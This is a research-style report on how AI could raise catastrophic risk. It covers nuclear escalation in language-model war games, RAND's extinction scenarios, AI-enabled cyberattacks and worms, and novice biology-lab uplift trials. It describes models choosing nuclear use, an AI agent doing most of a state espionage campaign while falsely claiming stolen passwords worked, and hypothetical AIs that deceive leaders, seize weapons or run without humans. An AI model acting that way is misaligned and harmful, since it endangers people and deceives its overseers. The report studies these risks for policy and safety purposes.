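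AI could also weaken deterrence by finding weapons that are meant to stay hidden. Submarines and mobile missile launchers deter an attack because they would survive it and could retaliate. Software that combines satellite images, sonar and radio signals might locate them. But to disarm an enemy, an attacker has to find almost everything, because one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten is about 35 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about one in a thousand.

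No government has publicly shown that it can track another's whole submarine fleet. But a country that merely fears its rival can do so might put more missiles on alert, let junior commanders fire them, or launch early in a crisis rather than lose them. Better tracking therefore mainly affects how likely nuclear war is. It could also make a war larger or smaller, because a successful first strike would reduce the retaliation, while a country that feared one might build more warheads. Smaller arsenals are the most exposed because an attacker has fewer weapons to find.

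Kempkey and colleagues similarly argue that AI mostly creates no new ways for regional wars to draw in great powers, but increases the pressure to escalate and weakens the restraints. The exception is the use of regional wars to test military AI, which can speed up an arms race. They also expect that AI crisis-management tools could offset some of the danger.

### War games with language models

Militaries are starting to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for planning and analysis, so researchers have begun to test what the models recommend in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, which didn't have to match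 their choice. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one and revealed the change only to the player who had made that choice.

The models often used nuclear weapons. Claude used at least tactical ones, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule replaced its choice of a smaller nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other.

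GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed. A deadline also meant a fixed number of turns, not less time to think. The result is therefore better evidence that a model's advice depends on how someone describes a crisis than evidence that haste leads to war.

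*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of whole games. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and the researchers varied the country the model was advising. They asked eight models each version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all.

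Repetition explains part of the gap between these low rates and Payne's high ones, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a player with a 1.9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 26 percent of games of that length. Much of the rest of the gap may come from the opponent, since each model in Payne's games was responding to another model that was also escalating.

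The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A government that tests a model with one wording could easily get different advice with another.

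The counterfactual test needs a comparison with people, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues ran the same crises with human players. An earlier experiment compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive, but it included no nuclear options. A more useful experiment would compare leaders advised by a model with leaders advised only by people. Until someone runs it, the games are a reason to keep language models away from launch decisions, but they don't provide an estimate of how much the models raise the chance of war.

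### A war to stop a rival's AI

The routes so far involve AI as a military tool, but countries could also go to war over AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, a country one year ahead could gain the equivalent of a ten-year lead in weapons. A rival that expected this might attack the leading country's data centres while it still could, and the leading country might retaliate.

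AI would give states a new reason to launch preventive attacks, which they have carried out or considered before. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing a bomb, and American officials in the early 1960s considered attacking China's nuclear programme.

The risk of nuclear war over AI is an old one made worse, because nuclear states could already destroy each other without AI, and AI gives them more occasions for war. Such a war couldn't happen without AI, but only its cause is new. Faulty wiring likewise added a new cause of house fires, which are much older than electricity. The new cause matters more for prevention than for deciding whether the risk is new, because a treaty that limits warheads would not reassure a government about its rival's data centres.

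The evidence that governments would act on this fear is thin. In every one of Payne's games about a shift of power between two states, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance moved against them. But the scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and the shift had nothing to do with AI. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, from the American research institute RAND, describes possible routes to war but concludes that AI probably wouldn't cause one. An attack on data centres would also have to escalate a long way before it became a nuclear war, and the attacker would know that it could escalate that far.

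### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Seven of the nine nuclear states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a broader commitment in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". China's more general account, reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

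The written statements released after the talks don't mention the military agreement that Bessent described, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The public therefore doesn't know which operations count as major, how either side would check that the other was complying, or what a human has to do to be "involved". An officer who approves a computer's recommendation in thirty seconds is involved, but Petrov was useful because he was free to disbelieve his computer's warning.

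A human decision also doesn't remove a model's influence, since the model may have written the human's options. The agreement doesn't address the fear of a decisive lead either, and Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to stay ahead of China. An earlier agreement may do more for the hotlines. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported in September that the two countries would create a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications.

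### RAND's search for a route to extinction

A nuclear war could kill billions of people without killing everyone. A RAND report of May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the method in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human as extinction.

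The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. They considered a government putting AI into the chain of command, an AI deceiving leaders with propaganda or falsified technical data, and an AI taking control of weapons through computer networks. Even an AI that launched every warhead would probably leave survivors. People are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to kill everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

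They couldn't rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The hard part would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves, and an AI would have to find and kill those survivors. The team did not judge how likely this was. (Whether a small group could start a pandemic is a different question, with a much lower threshold.)

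Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Industry can produce greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable, which carbon dioxide would not. The report accepts this as a true extinction threat but, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), finds it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing it.

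In every scenario, an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without them. The last matters most for the counterfactual test. Human factories could make the gases today, but a group that wanted everyone dead would have to hide a huge industrial project and then outlive nearly everyone else to deal with the survivors. An AI that could maintain its own machines might not have that problem. Extinction by these routes could therefore be a new risk, even though the tools are old and people could already use some of them to kill millions.

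The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI already in control could take as long as it needed to find survivors. It could also order some people to kill others, or trick a few into building weapons. This objection weakens RAND's argument that isolated communities would be hard to reach. But it assumes that humans have already lost control, and RAND's scenarios don't show how likely that is.

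## Large cyberattacks

In June 2017 hackers working for the Russian state released NotPetya, a program that permanently scrambled the files on the computers it reached. They had hidden it in accounting software that about 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used. NotPetya was a worm, meaning it copied itself from machine to machine without anyone directing it, and it soon spread through the internal networks of foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not recover the files. The shipping company Maersk came to a halt for a week, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*.

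Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, put the damage at $3 billion to $10 billion and lean towards the higher figure. Their main evidence is an academic study that found $1.8 billion in losses at eight large firms and another $7.3 billion in lost revenue among businesses further along the supply chain. That total may be too high because rivals probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low because it leaves out companies in Ukraine, where three quarters of the infected computers were.

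NotPetya may still be the most expensive cyberattack ever, and its makers did not need AI. WannaCry, a worm that North Korea had released a month earlier, did perhaps $1 billion to $4 billion of damage. It slowed sharply after seven hours, when a researcher registered a web address that happened to work as its off switch. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have done around $100 billion of damage.

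### What cybercrime costs today

Most of the harm from cybercrime comes from a huge number of small incidents. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the worldwide total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The highest estimate of the damage from NotPetya is 2 percent of that $500 billion. Individuals lose about $200 billion a year, mostly to fraud. Businesses lose another $200 billion to theft, extortion and repairs, and spending on defence makes up the remaining $100 billion.

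The FBI's figure for 2024 is far smaller, at $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints. It covers only losses reported to one American agency, and many victims never report a crime. It also counts mainly the money that criminals took. Lukosiute and colleagues instead scaled up surveys of British businesses and American individuals to the whole world, and included the cost of repairs and defence. Their method includes unreported crime, but it assumes that losses elsewhere, adjusted for the size of each economy, resemble those in two rich countries.

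Estimates of losses from scams alone show the same gap. *'What a fool I was'* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) compares $15.9 billion in reported losses with estimates above $500 billion. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, cites worldwide scam losses of $442 billion, more than twice what Lukosiute and colleagues think individuals lose to all cybercrime. So $500 billion is a reasonable central figure for the baseline, but it is very uncertain.

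If that estimate is roughly right, a 20 percent increase would add $100 billion of harm a year without any new kind of attack. The top of its confidence interval is ten times the bottom, so Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that a gradual increase due to AI wouldn't show up in the totals. They suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-written code in captured malware.

### Why no cyberattack has caused mass death

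Hackers have attacked hospitals, power companies and governments for decades, but no cyberattack has yet killed large numbers of people. Depending on the kind of attack, the attackers may have lacked skilled labour, knowledge of flaws that defenders hadn't found, a motive, or a way to turn a computer fault into physical harm.

Worms depended on a scarce kind of code that Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", which uses a flaw in widely used software to take control without the victim clicking on anything. Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly spent nearly a year developing the elite exploit used in both 2017 worms. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and North Korea and Russia had both used it within about two months. The 2017 worms were the only major worm attacks after 2009 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use. Brokers pay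 $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, but the price would collapse if ordinary hackers could write them.

Skilled labour mattered too. Anyone could download the leaked tools, but only states managed to turn them into a highly destructive worm before most computers had the patch.

Lack of motive was much less of an obstacle. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of computers. Better security has since made this much harder, but there is little reason to think people stopped wanting to do it.

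An attack on a power grid needs more people and more planning. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* summarises a scenario that Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge devised long before today's AI models. In it, hackers cut off power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States, some people die, and economic losses reach as much as a trillion dollars.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that even $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for a week, roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. One ten-thousandth of that would be about 280,000 people without power for six hours, close to what Russian hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015.

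The larger attack is difficult because it requires coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets at once; GovAI found no single technical obstacle to it. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but outside a war they have good reason to fear retaliation. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. Smaller attacks are much easier. In the summer of 2026, Iranian hackers used fairly unsophisticated means to shut down a minor British power plant for several days, but did little damage, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*.

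The hardest part of causing mass death with a cyberattack is producing the physical effect, since wiping a hard disk hurts nobody directly. People die when electricity, clean water or medical care fails for long enough that backups run out, and engineers can often restart equipment or operate it by hand before then. Few attackers have a reason to try, because criminals want victims who can pay, and a government that intends to kill very many people could use the missiles it already has.

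### What AI now supplies

AI has become good at the two technical parts of a large cyberattack, which are finding and exploiting flaws and doing skilled work. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, models try to take over a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps in February 2026 and never finished. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts.

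Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. A review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was less clear. The lead in exploiting flaws matters more for worms. Halstead and Righetti note that in 2025 the leading models were already good at finding flaws but poor at writing exploits, so Mythos Preview improved most at the skill earlier models lacked.

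OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities as Critical, its highest level, on 1 September 2026. On 7 August, it had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that rating. Experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system with strong protections. OpenAI says the model found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's public release two days after the rating, with restrictions on its most advanced cyber abilities.

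An outside evaluator was slightly more cautious. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws. But the model had no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Irregular and OpenAI may partly disagree about what counts as hardened, since OpenAI's threshold requires success against many hardened systems.

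AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder test. It used Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

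AISI's blog post on the test gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost as $168. That would pay an NSA hacker for about two hours' work, at the salary of roughly $177,000 that Halstead and Righetti use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The missing security team may matter most. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evasion, scoring 52 percent against 51, so alert defenders might have stopped some of the attacks. The 12 successes were also all on one network, and they are much weaker evidence about a bank's network than about the one tested. Britain's cyber security agency still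 told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

AI models do not give anyone a reason to attack, and breaking into a computer system does not by itself cause physical harm. AI could help an attacker learn how a water plant works, but the attacker would still have to overcome the plant's manual controls and safety equipment.

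### Attacks with AI so far, and a model of what comes next

The best-known attack by people using an AI agent did far less harm than readers might expect from these tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. The group broke into only a few of its targets and stole data. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic reported no deaths or physical damage, and the group could presumably have done the same work without AI if it had used more staff.

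*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, estimates how much AI adds to the risk from nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a powerful state spying on another. For each kind, the researchers used the expected-harm formula, but split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. They estimated every term without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a future AI that could solve every task in two sets of hacking tests.

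With the AI of October 2025, risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for fraudulent emails from amateurs, because AI can gather information about victims and write to each of them personally. The increase came mainly from the number of attackers in some scenarios, and from the chance of success or the damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because attackers who try more often run a greater risk of arrest. The number of attackers using ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) against small firms rose, but the number targeting large firms hardly changed.

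Estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The explanation given was that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled hackers or slow them down. But the method may account for part of the drop. Nine human experts estimated the scenario of ransomware against small firms, while a language model simulating five experts produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios. The model's uncertainty ranges tended to be too narrow, which lowered some averages. Where the humans and the model estimated the same scenario, the humans expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large.

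The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the AI they assumed is now old. The best model they considered had solved 55 percent of the tasks in one of the two sets. By July 2026 the leading score on that set was about 93 percent, according to Anterola and colleagues. On those tests, current AI is therefore closer to the hypothetical future model, for which the researchers estimated significantly higher risks.

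### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders can use the same models. Microsoft's AI system found 16 of the flaws the company repaired in one monthly update, according to The Verge Today's *AI cybersecurity updates for MDASH, Mythos, and GPT-5.5* (2026). AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for faults in its own research platform, and found and fixed several. Defenders also have some advantages over attackers, since a software company has its own source code, can search it for flaws before selling the product, and doesn't need to hide the search.

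After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a patch, and every user has to install it. Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaws NotPetya used months before the attack, but many companies hadn't installed it. NotPetya could also spread to patched computers by using passwords it had stolen from unpatched ones.

A patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old software with the new shows where the flaw was. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. If a company needs 20 days to install a patch and attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw, the company installs the patch in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the company is exposed for 15 days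 each time.

Some systems can't be patched. The computer that controls a pump in a water plant may run for decades, long after its manufacturer has stopped supporting it, and the operator may be unable to shut the plant down for an update. Owners can disconnect the equipment from the internet or put other protections in front of it, but AI that finds more flaws does little to help them fix them.

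One remedy is to give defenders the best models first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters about giving defenders a model four months before it became freely available. The typical respondent expected this to reduce the risk of worms, but several doubted that four months would be enough. After the 2017 leak, most organisations needed several months to install an available patch.

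Another defense is to stop attackers from using the models. In OpenAI's tests of whether Astra could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and blocks suspicious activity, so the true chance could be much lower.

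Anterola and colleagues calculate that safeguards on a model as capable as Mythos Preview would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5 percent of its level under ordinary public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that ordinary public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. Both figures depend on the researchers' own assumptions and leave out any benefit to defenders.

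Over several years, defenders of well-maintained software may gain the advantage, as they did against the amateur worms of the early 2000s. In the meantime, attackers probably benefit more against hospitals, small firms and old industrial equipment, because flaws there take longer to fix.

### Criminals, small groups and states

Cybercrime is an existing risk that AI makes worse. Criminals already take hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and AI lets them deceive more people and break into more small firms. Total losses could rise greatly even if no single attack stands out. AI companies' safety rules mostly cover single disasters, as Lukosiute and colleagues point out, so they could leave out most of this increase.

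Worms on the scale of NotPetya are coming within reach of small groups and lone hackers, which is a new risk. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that a lone hacker could produce one without further help at close to zero, and the chance for groups between lone hackers and states at 0.1 to 5 percent. They also surveyed people about a scenario in which freely available AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits within three months. In that scenario, the estimated chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold. Only about 20 people answered, so these numbers are rough.

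The typical expert in the survey did not expect AI to reach that level until 2031, a forecast that Halstead and Righetti now consider too conservative. When they wrote, no model that capable was publicly available without safeguards. They think a model as capable as Mythos Preview might meet the condition if its developer published the weights.

Capable states gain less, because they could already do most of this. Halstead and Righetti give the strongest ones a 90 to 100 percent chance of being able to produce a destructive worm. Weaker states, such as North Korea, have more to gain, because their estimated chance is only 5 to 60 percent. GovAI finds the effect on strong states unclear, because AI could let them attack with less money and fewer specialists, but fear of retaliation would still restrain them. That fear would restrain them less during a war, because a government already under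 attack has less to lose by attacking a power grid.

Many more attacks might amount to a new kind of risk even if each attack is familiar. Axios' *The Big One* (2026), which draws on interviews with seven former officials and security experts, argues that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by making existing tools faster and more numerous. This is plausible because repair teams have limited capacity. Suppose a country's specialists can restore ten hospitals a week. They can keep up if criminals disable eight a week, but if that number rises by 50 percent to twelve, the backlog grows by two every week and reaches 52 hospitals after six months. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that the American government already needs to manage smaller attacks better, so it may not have much spare capacity.

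Cyberattacks that disabled a dozen hospitals a week could kill people, but they would not be a new risk in the strict sense, because the US and Chinese governments could carry them out without AI if they were willing to. The US Department of Defense has around 50,000 cyber staff, according to an estimate that Halstead and Righetti cite, and China may have at least as many. AI could give a criminal gang the equivalent of a much larger staff, which would put such attacks within the gang's reach for the first time.

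A better candidate for a new risk is a worm that carries its own AI. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that AI agents make such worms possible, and Scientific American describes a prototype that researchers kept inside an isolated virtual environment. Older worms follow fixed instructions, so one patch or off switch can stop them almost everywhere. That would not work against a worm that finds a different way into each computer. The harm might still not be new, since a state could already have caused $100 billion of damage with a better-built NotPetya. The risk would be new if the worm could keep spreading despite every measure that stopped earlier ones, which nobody has yet seen happen outside a laboratory.

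## A pandemic started by a small group

A contagious disease keeps spreading without further effort from whoever released it, so a few people with the right pathogen could do enormous harm. The test case here is an outbreak that a small group starts on purpose, without a government's help, and that kills at least 100,000 people. Before modern AI, the Soviet government could have caused a deadlier outbreak, but a rich Japanese sect that wanted mass death came nowhere near killing that many people.

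### A government that could and a sect that couldn't

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest programme in history to make them. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and had its own laboratories, factories and test site. Its staff prepared anthrax, smallpox and other diseases for use in war. Smallpox spreads from person to person, and countries stopped vaccinating against it after health workers wiped out the natural disease in the late 1970s. A smallpox attack in the 1980s could have started a pandemic.

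The Soviet biological weapons programme had money, experienced specialists, time and state protection. But the government had little reason to use smallpox as a weapon, since it could have spread back to Soviet cities and a nuclear-armed enemy might have retaliated. The programme also endangered Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

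The sect, Aum Shinrikyo, had the motive that the Soviet government lacked. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied the end of the world, and his followers tried to kill large numbers of people in Tokyo. The sect had a lot of money and scientifically trained members, and the police largely left it alone for several years. In the early 1990s it tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax. Members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, but nobody died because the strain was harmless. The sect was more successful with chemical weapons, and in March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

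Aum's biologists lacked experience with dangerous organisms and didn't work out why their weapons kept failing. Because they worked in secret, they couldn't ask anyone who might have known. But their failure is limited evidence about pandemics, because neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin spreads from person to person, so even a successful attack would not have started a growing outbreak. Aum is also only one case, and a more patient sect might have done better.

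A lone expert can succeed where Aum failed. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had years of experience and a suitable laboratory, which few people have. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials needed to make a harmful biological agent. Without AI, then, some governments and a limited number of specialists have some chance of causing a deliberate outbreak, and everyone else has almost none. AI would change this most by giving ordinary people the expertise that Aum's members lacked.

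### 153 novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, written tests suggested that AI could do that. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). In another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent.

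AI did not help the novices on one long virology task, where those with only the internet scored slightly higher. The researchers suspect this was because everyone received the key scientific paper in advance, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of AI's help on the other tasks may have come from finding information.

A person can answer biology questions on a screen without being able to do the laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, therefore ran a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind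 and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had to complete three core tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and blocked email and messaging so nobody could ask an expert. The internet group had search engines and videos but no chatbots, so its tools resembled OpenAI's 2021 baseline for novices.

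AI made no significant difference to overall success. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model.

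The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range runs from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. A very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

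The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. Completing all three tasks therefore did not show that someone could build a virus alone. These omissions make the trial look easier than an attack, but the time limit may have made it harder. A determined group could take years, as Aum did, and share the work.

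According to METR's account, written by one of the trial's co-authors, novices may not have used the models as well as they could have. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more were no better at keeping cells alive, so asking too little was not the whole problem.

### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

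In November 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in which Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues reviewed the trial participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The review weakens the conclusion many readers drew from the trial, that what novices lack is practical skill.

They concentrated on joining pieces of DNA, the only task on which the AI group had done worse than the internet group. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection and the right way to join them. People can solve this problem entirely on a computer, so AI should have been especially useful.

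Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got far enough to ask for materials, and 29 of those began the hands-on work with a workable plan. In their final attempts, 27 of the others used a combination of materials that could not work, and four had the right materials but the wrong method. Only 12 people completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having asked for the right materials, so it looked as though nearly everyone knew what to do but most could not do it. However, many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that they often used them.

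Of those 29 people, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on work would have been 12 out of 56, about 21 percent, on the original count. Practical skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and wrong advice from the models explains many of the failures. If all 60 people who asked for materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

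That figure is probably too high, because people who recognised bad advice may also have been more careful in the hands-on work. Practical skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The reanalysis also covers only one task, but an attacker would have to succeed at many.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit. But this evidence is about the quality of the advice, and a novice would still have to follow it.

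Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. One reason is that new models come out quickly. A METR author notes that four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so money is less of an obstacle than finding people able to run one. A new $3.4 million project will study how well AI's scores on written tests predict laboratory results, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

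When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 64 percent on planning tasks if they had access to AI, against 37 percent for a group with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Such biologists may be more dangerous than novices with the same model, since they can spot a wrong answer and already know how to work in a laboratory. No published trial has measured how much AI helps people like them with the physical work.

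### The dispute over practical skill

Peppin and colleagues doubted that AI had added much to the danger. They reviewed the studies available before the Active Site trial and found that no study comparing AI with the internet had clearly shown a significant increase in people's ability to plan an attack. They add that getting information is only an early step, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and then has to release the pathogen.

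Their argument about the later steps remains strong, but their evidence about the first step is old. The studies used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the biologists in Anthropic's 2026 test did improve significantly at planning. Models also now score so high on written tests that many of the questions no longer distinguish between them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks, which researchers expect to matter more for real attacks.

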